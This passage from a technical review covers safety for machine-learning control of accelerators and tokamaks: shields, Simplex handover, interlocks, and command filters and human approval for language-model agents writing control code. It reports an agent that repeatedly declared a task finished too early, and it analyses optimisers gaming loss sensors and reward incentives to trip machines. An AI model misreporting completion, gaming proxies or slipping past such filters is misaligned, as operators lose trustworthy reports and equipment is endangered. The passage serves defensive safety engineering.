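| TCV, 2022 | Coil currents and plasma stability, among others | A conventional controller started the plasma |
| DIII-D tearing avoidance, 2024 | Predicted likelihood of tearing | Minimum beam power and a cap on beam torque |
| DIII-D shape control, 2025 | No more than 16 cm from the target shape | Fixed command range; fast vertical controller that operators could leave on |
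| EXL-50U, 2026 | Less than 5 cm from the midplane | Voltage limits and a preset time window |
| ITER-scale simulation, 2026 | Thermal energy between 100 and 700 MJ | Ranges and maximum steps for current, heating and shape |

None of the four papers on real tokamaks reports an independent interlock acting at one of these limits, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the policies and the machines' interlocks work together.

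### Limiting the average number of violations

Constrained reinforcement learning counts violations separately from the reward. If cₖ is the cost at step k, for example 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, the task is to

maximise E[Σ rₖ], subject to E[Σ cₖ] ≤ d,

where d is the cost allowed per run. A common method maximises

E[Σ rₖ] − λ(E[Σ cₖ] − d).

Training raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below d. λ acts as a penalty that adjusts itself, so designers choose an acceptable rate of violations instead of guessing how large P should be.

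But the limit applies to the average over many runs. With d = 0.01, a policy may violate the limit ten times in 1,000 runs and still meet the requirement exactly. If the runs are independent and each has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% in 100 runs,

and more than 99.99% in 1,000. All ten violations could also occur in a single run, since the average says nothing about how they are spread.

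Setting d to zero does not solve this problem, because training can only estimate the average from a finite number of simulated runs. By the rule of three used earlier for the LHC's beam dumps, it would take 30,000 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in 10,000, and the result would hold only for the simulator. An average limit is better suited to gradual wear, such as the damage that small beam losses caused to cavities at the Spallation Neutron Source, than to disruptions at ITER, which require protection in every run.

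### Correcting each action

A shield checks every action the policy proposes. Unlike a simple command filter, it predicts what the action would do, using the latest measurements and a model of the machine. It replaces the action if the result could be unsafe.

For quantities that change continuously, engineers can build a shield from a control barrier function h(x), where x now stands for the state of the machine. They define h to be positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The shield permits only actions that satisfy

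dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. Close to the limit it must fall slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If the machine starts in a safe state, then

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt),

so h stays above zero.

Suppose a magnet's current I must not exceed 100 amperes, and the policy chooses the rate u at which it changes. With h = 100 − I, the condition becomes

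u ≤ α(100 − I).

If α is 2 per second, the shield allows the current to rise by up to 20 amperes per second at 90 amperes, but only 2 amperes per second at 99. If the policy outputs a rise of 50 amperes per second at 90 amperes, the shield reduces it to 20. With several controls, the shield usually picks the permitted combination closest to the policy's output.

To calculate dh/dt, the shield needs a model of how the machine changes,

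dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes what the machine does by itself and g describes the effect of the controls. If the model is wrong, the guarantee can fail. In the magnet example, suppose the real current always rises 4 amperes per second faster than the shield expects. It can then settle at 100 + 4/2 = 102 amperes, above the limit. A safety margin can compensate for a model error of known size.

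The controls must also be strong enough to satisfy the condition, so for an unstable plasma, h must reach zero well before the plasma touches the wall, at the point where the coils can only just bring it back.

A shield works no matter how badly the policy was trained, but it depends on the sensors and on equipment that carries out its commands. A shield would not have prevented the accident at J-PARC, where the magnet's power supply did not follow the commands it was sent.

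### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex arrangement, engineers pair the policy with a simple controller whose behaviour they can verify. A monitor lets the policy run but switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it. Unlike an interlock that only cuts power, the simple controller can keep a plasma in place during a ramp-down.

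The hard part is deciding when to switch. In a simplified model, a plasma's vertical displacement z follows

dz/dt = γz + bu,

where γ is now the growth rate of the instability, u is the coil voltage and b is its effect. If the voltage cannot exceed U, the coils can bring the plasma back only while

|z| < bU/γ.

Suppose γ is 100 per second and the coils at full voltage can move the plasma at 5 metres per second. Recovery is then possible only within 5 cm of the centre, even if the wall is much farther away. If the switch takes 2 milliseconds and the policy pushes the wrong way at full voltage during that time, the monitor must act by the time the plasma is about 3.2 cm from the centre.

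Coils can recover a more unstable plasma only from a much smaller displacement. The TCV policy controlled a plasma with a growth rate of more than 1,400 per second. At that rate, the coils in this example could recover the plasma only within 3.6 mm of the centre.

EXL-50U used a simpler arrangement, in which the policy took control for a preset period and the normal control system handled the rest of the discharge. Xing and colleagues report stable control during these periods across more than ten discharges. In seven that they analysed in detail, the average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as with the normal controller, and the policy used less coil voltage.

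In one discharge, the policy controlled the plasma from 550 to 750 milliseconds. The plasma stayed near the centre for the first half of that period. Then the plasma current began to ramp down, which changed how the plasma responded to the coils, and the oscillations grew. The policy kept control because its allotted time had not ended. The plasma moved widely after the normal controller took over, but Xing and colleagues do not count this against the policy because its period was over. A fairer test would include the handover, because a backup controller has to start from whatever state the policy leaves behind.

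This weakness matters because a tokamak reaches its safe state through a ramp-down. In its first test, the TCV policy lowered the plasma current as its targets required. The policy of Choi and colleagues could not shut down ITER because the lowest current target it can set is 10 million amperes, so another controller would have to complete the shutdown. Researchers now study ramp-downs as a separate topic, as in Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*.

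Subbotin and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future power plants, in which machine protection acts whenever the plasma leaves the range of conditions the policy was trained on. The monitor would have to recognise when this happens, but the group notes that the plasma's temperature and pressure are rarely available in real time. The rule could also cause false trips, since a policy trained at low heating power kept control of a strongly heated plasma at DIII-D, although less precisely.

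### ITER's separate interlocks

ITER divides control and protection among three systems. The plasma control system keeps the plasma within its specified ranges. If it responds inadequately, or the plant needs protection for another reason, the central interlock system quickly shuts down the plasma and equipment. A central safety system protects people and the environment. According to ITER, the interlock and safety systems act fully independently of CODAC, the central control system that connects the plant's instruments.

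ITER's interlocks aim to prevent any failure of the conventional controls from seriously damaging the machine, according to a presentation by CERN (2016). The interlock system connects to the quench detectors, magnet discharge units, heating beams and disruption mitigation system, which injects material into the plasma to spread its energy more evenly over the wall.

A learned policy would belong in the plasma control system, where it could not override the interlocks. However, the interlocks rely partly on the control system to report when it has lost control of the plasma. A policy following a false sensor reading might never trigger this report, so the interlocks also need their own measurements.

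An emergency shutdown of ITER could do some damage even when it works as designed. A false trip at the LHC usually causes hours of downtime, but one at ITER could also wear the wall. That is a strong reason to put a backup controller between the policy and the interlocks, to attempt a controlled ramp-down first if there is time.

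## Language-model agents that write control code

Bayesian optimisers and trained policies choose settings for a procedure that people have written, but language-model agents can also write the procedure. At the Advanced Light Source, an agent turns typed requests into scripts that move parts of the accelerator. At Duke University, another writes the code for an experiment on trapped ions. Both laboratories have put a command filter between the agent and the hardware, and require people to approve some commands.

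### A larger space of commands

The optimiser at Brookhaven proposed values for 19 settings, so a program could check any of its 10¹⁹ possible proposals by comparing each value with the allowed range for that setting.

A script can write to any channel it can reach, in any order and any number of times. An agent with access to 10,000 channels, each with ten possible values, has 10⁵ possible commands at every step. There are therefore (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible scripts with ten writes, before counting different delays between them. A filter can still check whether each value is within a range, but the order of commands can also be dangerous. In CERN's 2004 accident, a controller cut a magnet's current without first blocking the beam extraction.

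A script can also use a measurement to decide what to do next. Each yes-or-no measurement can double the number of paths through the code, so 20 of them can produce about a million paths, too many for most checks to cover in advance.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* that in earlier automation of quantum experiments, researchers coded the whole procedure and the algorithm only searched its parameters. The paper treats this as a limitation because people have to write and maintain every routine. It also gave the hardware some protection, since no new code reached it between trials.

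### From a typed request to a scan

The Advanced Light Source agent runs on Osprey, an open-source framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Hellert and colleagues follow one request about the ring's insertion devices from start to finish. These devices are arrays of magnets that make the electrons emit X-rays, and the gap between the magnets affects both the X-rays and the electron beam. The user asked the agent to find the range of gaps used in the previous three days, then move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while measuring the height of the beam.

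The agent first wrote a plan listing each step and the earlier results that step depended on. It then used a small set of lookup functions to find the right channels in a database of about 10,000 important ones, out of more than 230,000 in the control system. This search matters for safety because a mistake could send a reasonable value to the wrong device.

After retrieving the old gap values, the agent wrote separate scripts to calculate the range, run the scan and plot the results. For each script, it first described what the code should do, then specified the output, and finally wrote the code. Hellert and colleagues say that asking for the code in a single step can produce fragile and overcomplicated results. Software screened each script for risky patterns, and an operator had to approve anything that wrote to the control system. The scripts ran in containers, which are software environments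 with limited access to anything outside them.

The scan had 30 points. At each one, the script waited 5 seconds for the device to settle and then took five readings in about a second. If it visited every point in both directions, the waiting and measuring took

60 × 6 s = 6 minutes per device,

plus the time to move the magnets. The whole measurement lasted about an hour and found no significant difference in beam height between closing and opening the gaps.

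Hellert and colleagues say the agent cut preparation time by two orders of magnitude, from several hours of scripting to a few minutes. This is an estimate for one task, and they do not report a timed comparison. Going from four hours to four minutes, for example, would be a factor of 60. With the hour of measurement included, the total would fall from about five hours to just over one.

### What "operator-standard" safety covers

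Hellert and colleagues write that the agent worked within "operator-standard safety constraints", a phrase they do not define. They attribute the constraints to the agent's connection with EPICS, the control software that the laboratory's operators also use. The phrase therefore seems to mean that the agent's commands go through the same software as an operator's and are subject to the same limits. The approval requirement and Osprey's configurable channel limits apply in addition to these.

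This gives the agent no more authority than an operator, but an operator can damage an accelerator. Hellert and colleagues do not describe the ring's interlocks or say whether any of them tripped. The scan also stayed within gaps that the devices had used in the previous three days, so it tested the limits only mildly.

Osprey's *Architecture Overview* gives a simpler example of the checks. An operator asks the agent to raise the current in a steering magnet by 0.5 amperes. The agent finds the channel, reads a present value of 1.2 amperes and requests 1.7. The software first checks a master switch that can disable all writes. It then compares the request with the channel's minimum, maximum and largest permitted step. If the request passes, the operator sees the channel name and the new value and decides whether to approve the change.

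The laboratory can require approval every time, never, or on a "selective" setting, in which the language model decides whether to ask. The selective setting makes human approval depend on the agent, and an agent that misjudges a command may also misjudge whether someone should review it. In *Osprey* (2025), Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc explain that operators can change the approval setting with a short typed command while the system is running. The LHC allows interlock masks only with a weak beam, but Osprey's documentation describes no similar condition for relaxing approval.

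### Osprey at other accelerators

In February 2026, Berkeley Lab's *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators* announced a project to extend the agent to other facilities. By May, Osprey was in place at seven U.S. Department of Energy accelerator facilities, according to Hellert, Martino and colleagues in *Status of Osprey*. Berkeley Lab's *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team* gives the number as eight.

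The agent's role varies between laboratories. At Fermilab, it compared logbook entries with live readings and found within minutes that an old explanation of a problem did not fit the machine's current configuration. Experts confirmed the finding, and the agent did not need to change any settings.

At the Linac Coherent Light Source, by contrast, the agent set up an entire optimisation during live operation, which substantially increased the intensity of the X-ray pulses. It used records of earlier runs to select the algorithm, the objective, the settings to vary and their ranges. In the experiments at the Paul Scherrer Institute, accelerator experts chose the ranges. If a language model chooses them, they are no longer a check on the AI, and the only fixed limits left are in the command filter and the machine itself.

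The Advanced Photon Source, near Chicago, gives the agent less freedom. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, report that the agent there mostly reads data and can write only to listed channels within set limits. When it measures the quality of the injected beam, it selects the configuration for an existing scan routine instead of writing the scan itself. Du and colleagues recommend this approach wherever a tested routine exists. Using one brings back the fixed list of parameters with ranges, which a filter can check easily, but the agent loses some of the flexibility that made it useful for unusual requests.

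They also note that the accelerator, unlike an individual instrument, has no natural boundary that would confine an agent to one part of its single control system, which has a few million channels. Osprey does not yet decide between two agents that want to control the same equipment. This has not mattered in practice because writes are rare, but Du and colleagues expect to need a solution as agents become more numerous and autonomous.

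Osprey is likely to spread further. Berkeley Lab's *Super Intelligence for Particle Accelerators Gets Another Boost* announces several years of funding for 16 institutions. The institutions plan to install Osprey at more accelerators and connect it to digital twins, simulations that mirror a real machine. An accurate digital twin could let the filter test a script before the script reaches the accelerator.

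### Simulating a script before it runs

Wang and colleagues use an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to write control code for a trapped-ion experiment at Duke. Electric fields hold a calcium ion and a molecular ion in a vacuum, and lasers cool and control them. The agent's code sets the timing, frequency and strength of the laser pulses. The group assumes that the agent has no harmful intentions but may make mistakes or be misled by text in a log or error message.

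Every command from the agent goes first to a filter, which runs under its own account on the laboratory's computers. The filter checks each new script for forbidden kinds of code, then runs it on a separate computer that simulates the control hardware. The simulation produces a line-by-line record of what the script would do, including each frequency, voltage and pulse. The filter compares these operations with the limits the operators have set for each device.

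If every operation is within its bounds, the filter issues an approval that the agent can use only once, and only for a call with exactly the same contents. If an operation exceeds a bound, the filter blocks the script. If the simulation is inconclusive, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person.

Some actions always need a person's approval, such as turning off the field that holds the ions, which would lose them all. The agent also needs approval to use instruments outside the simulation, such as the waveform generator it used to cancel magnetic noise. An approval can cover a set number of repetitions, and operators can revoke it at any time.

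To measure false rejections, the group submitted 631 realistic calibration scripts to the filter, which approved them all. By the rule of three, the false rejection rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, provided that future scripts resemble those tested. They ran the test at the University of Maryland on a second system, with live control hardware but no trapped ions. The test did not measure how often the filter misses a dangerous command. Wang and colleagues also ran adversarial tests, in which the filter enforced the declared limits within its intended scope, and they identified remaining gaps that they plan to address.

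The filter is designed to check only whether the hardware stays within its limits, not whether the experiment is sensible. Its guarantee covers only scripts whose hardware operations are fixed before any measurement, as they were for the calibrations in the study. The guarantee also depends on operators writing the bounds correctly, including any limit on a combination of devices, such as the total power of several channels that feed one laser beam.

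### What a person can catch

Human approval can help with questions that a range check can't settle. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing et al., 2026) describes an agent at an experimental station of the Advanced Light Source. A scientist asked it to build a control panel for moving samples and named the motors in everyday terms. The agent flagged one uncertain match for checking but assigned another name to the wrong motor without warning. A command from that panel could have been within the motor's range and still moved the wrong part.

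The software let the scientist review the code before it ran, but the scientist noticed the error only after the agent had built the panel, and then had the agent correct it. A person who knows the equipment may therefore recognise a mistake more easily in a finished panel than in the code that produces it. If the code had moved a motor immediately, the correction would have come too late.

People can also tell when an agent is pursuing a bad plan. In the Duke experiment, the agent tried to cancel magnetic noise from the 60 Hz power line by adjusting the overall strength and delay of a correcting signal. This helped at first, but the agent kept at it after progress stopped and repeatedly declared the task finished too early. With advice from an operator, it switched to correcting each frequency in the noise separately. The ion's quantum state then stayed coherent for about 1.5 milliseconds,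 up from about 0.18.

When Wang and colleagues later asked the same model the relevant physics questions one at a time, it answered them correctly. They conclude that the model had the necessary knowledge but did not use it during a long session. This was a single campaign, and the agent's mistakes affected the quality of the experiment, not its safety. But a script can follow a poor strategy while staying within every hardware limit, and the filter would not stop it.

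### Speed and fatigue

An approval takes seconds at best, too slow to stop many accelerator faults once they begin, so it can only work before a command.

Approving each command individually also becomes impractical when there are many. In the insertion-device scan, one device needed about 60 gap changes. At ten seconds each, the approvals would have added ten minutes to a six-minute measurement. Approving the whole script is much quicker, but then the operator has to predict from the code what all 60 changes will do.

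Fatigue is harder to measure. If an operator reviews 200 proposals a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, a dangerous one will appear about every five days, after the operator has approved roughly a thousand harmless ones. Therac-25 operators fell into a similar routine of resuming treatment after error messages. Neither the paper on the insertion-device scan nor *Status of Osprey* reports how often operators rejected or changed a proposal, so there is little evidence of how carefully operators review proposals.

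Laboratories have tried several ways to reduce the number of approvals. Lightfall requires confirmation only before actions such as moving a motor farther than a set distance or aborting and resetting a scan. This is safer than Osprey's selective setting because a fixed rule determines when confirmation is needed, but the rule would miss a short movement that causes a collision.

Another option is to approve a whole series of experiments at once. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs sample injections in an automated laboratory. A person approves the objective, method, list of samples, injection volume and maximum number of injections. The agent can then work without further approval but cannot exceed those terms. The person can give this one decision proper attention, but has to make it before seeing any results. The Stop button cancels the agent's current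 turn but does not interrupt an injection that the instrument has already started.

Human approval can also be lost when one program relies on another to provide it. Du and colleagues describe a program that passes agents' commands to instruments at the Advanced Photon Source. It has no approval step because its designers expect the agent software to provide one. Du and colleagues warn that if somebody connects agent software without that step, the agent will operate the hardware with no human review.

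Fermilab is more cautious in its plans for a new control system. In *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) recommend treating all language-model output as suggestions that need human oversight and testing. They recommend that model-written code go through version control and review by colleagues, and they prefer models that support people's work rather than autonomous agents.

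This caution fits how little the laboratory has automated so far. Its control system manages more than 500,000 devices, setpoints and readings, and most of its automation is at level 0 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 1 includes scripts that adjust the machine to a target chosen by a person. Scans in which an optimiser chooses the next setting are at level 2, and most of these are still being developed under expert supervision.

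Review by colleagues is likely to find more errors than a quick approval in the control room, and it suits a routine that a laboratory will use many times. For a one-off measurement, waiting for review could use up much of the time the agent saves. Du and colleagues combine the two approaches by having experts review a procedure once and then letting agents reuse it. They still recommend confirmation before actions with serious or irreversible effects.

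### Are the filters independent?

The table tests the two filters against the design rules that accelerator engineers apply to critical interlocks.

| Test | Osprey | Trapped-ion filter |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensor | No. It compares requested values with stored limits | No. It checks a simulation and does not measure the apparatus |
| Own way to stop the hardware | No. It can refuse a command but has no separate shutdown circuit | No. It can refuse a command but does not supervise a script once it is running |
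| No complex software | No. It relies on programs, containers and configuration files | No. It relies on a simulator and several programs, though no language model takes part in its decisions |
| Fails safe | Partly. It refuses unlisted channels and values outside their range | Partly. It blocks scripts when the simulation is unavailable or inconclusive, but cannot make the hardware safe if a fault develops later |

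Neither filter is an interlock, and both would have missed some of the failures in the accident record. They could not have prevented the J-PARC accident, where the power supply was at fault, and neither could a shield. In the LHC's 2011 beam loss, a filter with suitable limits might have stopped the orbit feedback's largest corrections, but it could not have detected the wrong position reading.

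The trapped-ion filter comes closer to an interlock's standards than Osprey does because it rejects a command whenever it cannot reach a decision. It also predicts the effect of a whole script on the control hardware, while a range check tests one value at a time. But the prediction depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not yet reproduce every feature of the devices.

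A laboratory can make a filter more independent by moving it closer to the hardware. Du and colleagues recommend a separate gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the gateway would let the agent read certain channels and write only to those needed for a particular task. A change to the agent's code could not remove this restriction. The gateway would still be software on a network, so they also recommend putting limits in the equipment's firmware where possible.

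*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) applies a similar approach to a machine that coats mirrors with thin layers. The machine's existing control program enforces the agent's limits, so the connection to the agent needs no safety logic. Nobody has tested these limits against deliberate attempts to break them. The limits also don't model the coating process, so a recipe can stay within them and still produce a bad mirror. The researchers therefore judge the finished mirror separately.

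Du and colleagues describe an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller" and leave final authority with the existing machine protection. Pandolfi and colleagues likewise say that neither their agent nor its software tools are part of the safety system, and they rely on the device controllers and separate safety hardware to block dangerous commands from anyone. With that protection in place, even an imperfect filter can be useful because it stops many bad commands before they reach an interlock.

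The most robust protection in the trapped-ion experiment is for the oven that supplies the atoms that become ions. The oven's power supply is on a separate connection outside the main control system, and Wang and colleagues gave the agent no interface to it. This protection works without a filter, as long as nobody connects the power supply to something the agent can control, but a person has to turn on the oven when the trap needs new ions. The valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber is part of the control system, so its protection depends on a filter correctly rejecting any script that tries to operate it.

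## How automated tuning changes the load on interlocks

Engineers rate an interlock by how often it fails when it has to act, but the number of accidents also depends on how often it has to act. Automated tuning makes those occasions more frequent. An optimiser tries settings that no operator has used, and it can do so through nights and weekends. It also works close to the limits, because the best allowed setting is often at a limit.

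At the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), Kirschner and colleagues found a less obvious cause in CMA-ES, a common optimiser, which took larger steps as it approached the best settings. The loss hardly changed there, so the algorithm spread its trial points more widely when it had little left to gain.

In the same experiments, the optimisers that ignored the limits tripped the machine within 12 to 50 steps. An optimiser that takes one step a minute and trips once in 50 steps would cause 29 trips a day and reach 500 trips in less than three weeks. Even without an optimiser, PSI's proton accelerator tripped 1,192 times in 53 days of normal operation, or about 22 times a day (Li, Snuverink and colleagues, 2023, *Forecasting Particle Accelerator Interruptions Using Logistic LASSO Regression*). Some of those trips probably prevented no harm, so the number of true demands is lower.

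### Broken interlocks and coverage gaps

Suppose an interlock has a dangerous failure rate λ of 0.002 a year, staff test it once a year, and demands arrive at random at a rate of D a year. A silent failure causes an accident only if a demand comes before the next test. If a time s remains until that test, the probability is 1 − e^(−Ds). Averaging over a test interval T gives

accidents per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ (DT)].

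With 2 demands a year, the bracket is 0.57 and the result is about 0.0011 accidents a year. With 500 demands, the bracket is 0.998 and the result is 0.002. The result cannot rise above 0.002, because each failure leads to at most one accident, after which staff find the fault and repair it. Multiplying the average probability of failure on demand, λT/2 = 0.001, by the number of demands works only when demands are much rarer than tests. With 500 demands, it would wrongly give 0.5 accidents a year.

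Coverage gaps have no such ceiling. If a fraction g of demands involves a condition that the interlock cannot detect, then

accidents per year = g × D.

The table assumes that g is one in 1,000.

| Demands a year | Accidents a year from a broken interlock | Accidents a year from the coverage gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.0019 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 0.5 |

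At 2 demands a year, a broken interlock and the gap cause similar numbers of accidents. At 500, the gap causes more than 99% of accidents, and a second identical channel would prevent almost none of them. To keep accidents from the gap at 0.002 a year, the laboratory would have to narrow it to one demand in 250,000. Frequent testing also helps less at the higher rate. Testing daily instead of yearly cuts accidents from a broken interlock about 200-fold at 2 demands a year but only halves them at 500, because the next demand often comes before the next test.

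Automated search therefore makes coverage gaps matter more than random hardware faults. This assumes that somebody notices each accident. At HERA, nobody noticed the damage to a collimator during operation. An interlock that failed where damage goes unnoticed could let through every demand until the next test, and the figure of 0.5 would then apply to broken interlocks too. The calculation also assumes that frequent trips do not wear out the interlock and that the demands do not make it fail. In CERN's 2004 accident, the intense beam did cause the interlock to fail.

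The value of g is illustrative, and it may be higher for an optimiser, which can lose beam in ways nobody has simulated. A laboratory would probably close a gap after the first accident, so 0.5 a year is better read as an average wait of two years before that accident.

Adding more sensors of the same kind may not enable an interlock to detect a fault it currently misses. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) estimates that matching the LHC's density of beam loss monitors would take 12,000 of them around the proposed FCC-ee. Even then, they would be unlikely to detect the start of a vertical instability, because the beam will be so thin vertically. The study recommends looking into fast beam position monitors that can trigger a beam dump themselves.

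### Optimising against the sensor

An optimiser may also shift beam losses to parts of the machine that the loss monitors cover poorly. At PSI, the optimisers tried to reduce a weighted sum of loss signals, which allowed for the uneven spacing of the monitors and for the weaker radioactivity that low-energy losses leave behind. Such a sum is a proxy for the harm the laboratory wants to avoid, and an algorithm can lower it either by losing less beam or by losing beam where the monitors respond weakly.

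For example, suppose the beam loses 10 watts beside a monitor that registers all of it, so the reading is 10 watts. New magnet settings then move the loss to a place where the nearest monitor registers only 2% of it. If the beam loses 100 watts there, the reading falls to 2 watts, and the optimiser records an 80% improvement even though the loss has increased tenfold.

Noise and drift can also mislead an automated optimiser. If 100 settings have the same true loss, the lowest of 100 noisy readings will be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average, so an optimiser that keeps the lowest reading selects partly for measurement errors. If a monitor loses 1% of its original sensitivity every hour, after ten hours the latest settings will seem 10% better than the first ones even if nothing has changed. An interlock using the same monitor would by then trip at a loss 11% above its nominal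 threshold.

A reading may even reflect losses from another machine. At Fermilab, two accelerators share a tunnel and a set of loss monitors. *FPGA Architectures for Distributed ML Systems for Real-time Beam Loss De-blending* explains that when both carry intense beam, their losses overlap and staff find it hard to tell which machine caused them. An optimiser tuning one accelerator could be credited with a drop in losses from the other.

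The evidence that tuners exploit sensors in this way on accelerators is only by analogy. The LHC's orbit feedback in 2011 and the policy in the ITER-scale simulation both acted on readings from a faulty sensor, but neither searched for settings that made a sensor read low. Kirschner and colleagues report no such case at PSI. The limits on individual signals there would have caught losses that moved from one monitor to another, but not losses that moved to places no monitor covered.

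A laboratory can check for the problem with a measurement that the optimiser does not use, for example by comparing the beam current at the start and end of a section. Returning regularly to a reference setting reveals drift.

### What a tuner learns from a trip

At PSI, a trip erased the reading, but a partial reading can be worse than none. The Spallation Neutron Source sends out 60 pulses of protons a second, and the controllers of its accelerating cavities learn from each pulse how much power the next one will need. When a fault cuts a pulse short, the controller sets the power for another short pulse, so the next full-length pulse gets too little power and loses beam (Blokland, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2021, *Uncertainty aware anomaly detection to predict errant beam pulses*).

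In *Enhancements to the SNS Differential Current Monitor to Minimize Errant Beam*, Blokland, Peters and Southern describe a current monitor that compares each pulse with the previous one and aborts the beam after an unintended change. The abort also signals the cavity controller not to learn from the shortened pulse. An optimiser needs a similar signal, or it may treat the low loss reading from an interrupted trial as a good result.

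A tuner has more reason to avoid trips on machines that take longer to recover from them. At PSI, the beam returns automatically and a trip interrupts it for about 25 seconds, so a trial with a 10% chance of causing a trip has an expected delay of 2.5 seconds. For the same chance of a trip, the expected delay is at least 3 minutes at the Advanced Light Source and almost 11 minutes at the LHC.

Where recovery from a trip is this quick, a tuner could come to rely on the interlock to stop it. It could find the limit of a magnet setting to within 1% of its range in seven trials by halving the search interval each time. Perhaps half of those trials would trip the beam, and recovering from them would take less than two minutes at PSI. This strategy is efficient if the objective counts only time and beam quality, but every trip places another demand on the interlock and adds another chance of hitting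 a gap in its coverage.

Reinforcement learning can create an even stronger incentive to trip the machine. Suppose a policy loses 1 point per step for beam loss, and a trip deducts 20 points and ends the run. With 50 steps left, the policy would lose 50 points by continuing, so training favours tripping the machine. Designers can prevent this by making the trip penalty larger than the total beam-loss penalty the policy could avoid by ending the run early.

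These habits follow from the incentives, and trip records would show whether real tuners acquire them. A laboratory can also limit how many trips it allows before a person must step in. The Spallation Neutron Source already requires a person to step in after any trip with significant beam loss in its superconducting section. The beam stays off until an operator judges that it can return without further loss.

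### Forecasting trips at the Paul Scherrer Institute

If software could predict a trip, the laboratory might avoid it by briefly reducing the beam. Li, Zacharias and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Approach for Classification and Forecasting of Time Series*, tried to predict trips using records from 14 weeks of operation at PSI's proton accelerator in 2019. They turned 12.8-second stretches of data from 97 channels into images and trained a neural network to recognise those that came shortly before a trip.

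They assumed that reducing the current by 10% for a minute would prevent the trip. This costs as much beam as a 6-second stop, while a trip costs 25 seconds, so

time saved = 19 s × correct warnings − 6 s × false alarms.

Acting on the network's warnings saves time overall as long as there are no more than about three false alarms per correct warning. The network recognised 40 of 815 samples taken before trips (4.9%) and raised 75 false alarms on 44,110 samples from stable operation. It would have saved about half a second per trip, slightly less than a simpler statistical model would have.

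In the 2023 study, Li and colleagues explained the poor result. They compared the machine's state at different times before each trip and found clear changes only in the last 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, but the network's input data had ended at least a second before the trip. They replaced the network with a weighted sum of single readings from 376 channels, fitted so that most of the weights fell to zero. In a simulated live test, this model predicted 983 of the 1,192 trips (82.5%), with 222 false alarms, or about four a day. By the formula above, it would save 5.45 of the roughly 9.4 minutes lost to trips each day, whereas the neural network would have lost more time than it saved on the same test.

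However, 98% of the correct warnings came only 0.2 seconds before the trip, which is one time step in the data. The earlier study had left a full second between its samples and the trip, in case the signals were slightly misaligned in time and the network detected the trip itself. With a gap of one time step, some of the 983 successes may be detections of a trip already under way.

A response within 0.2 seconds is possible in principle. Li and colleagues calculate that a movable collimator could remove 10% of the beam in 67 milliseconds. But the time saved also depends on the reduction preventing the trip, which the 2021 paper warns may not happen in practice. Such a model can also go out of date quickly. The network described in the 2021 paper became unusable in 2020, when PSI restarted a beamline and some input channels disappeared.

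### Predicting bad pulses at the Spallation Neutron Source

At the Spallation Neutron Source, a predictor has about 16 milliseconds between pulses to decide whether to hold back the next one. Blokland and colleagues trained a neural network to compare the current of each new pulse with that of normal pulses. The training data were 4,000 pulses that came just before a bad pulse and 4,000 that did not, all recorded in March 2021.

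The network was meant to catch half of the pulses that would lose beam in the superconducting section, with false alarms on at most 0.05% of normal pulses. In tests on stored data, it caught more than 60% at that rate. It also caught more than 45% of the beam-loss pulses when trained only on pulses that were cut short without such loss. The false-alarm figure is uncertain because 0.05% of the roughly 12,000 normal comparisons in the test set is only six.

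The accelerator produces 5.2 million pulses a day, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would mean about 2,600 false alarms a day, compared with about five beam-loss trips. The predictor would prevent two or three of those trips, with roughly 1,000 false alarms for each one prevented. Blokland and colleagues give a precision of 0.999, meaning that almost every alarm would be correct, but this holds only if normal and bad pulses are equally common. In operation, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct, even counting as bad the roughly 200 shortened pulses a day that cause no significant loss.

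The false alarms are tolerable because each one holds back only four pulses. Together they would block 0.2% of the beam, while the prevented trips would recover about 0.1%. The main benefit would be less wear on the cavities. After one beam loss in July 2021, recovery took about an hour, and operators had to reduce the field in some cavities.

Blokland, Brown and colleagues, in *Online Machine Learning Version of the SNS Differential Beam Current Monitor*, then ran the predictor during normal operation. They built a copy of the current monitor so that they could change the software without affecting the original's ability to abort the beam. The predictor detected some bad pulses but was "not good enough to execute an abort". Its training data and reference pulses were out of date, and it classified a harmless change to one pulse a second as abnormal.

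Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2023) found that adding the beam settings as an input helped when they tested it on data from eight combinations of settings (*Robust Errant Beam Prognostics with Conditional Modeling for Particle Accelerators*).

| Predictor | Detected | False alarms | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, 2021 | 4.9% of samples before trips | 0.17% of stable samples | Stored data, 163 trips |
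| PSI, 2023 | 82.5% of trips | About 4 a day | Simulated live run, 1,192 trips |
| Spallation Neutron Source, 2021 | More than 60% | 0.05% of normal pulses | Stored data from one month |
| The same, eight settings, without settings as input | 24% | 0.1% | Stored data |
| The same, eight settings, with settings as input | 33% | 0.1% | Stored data |

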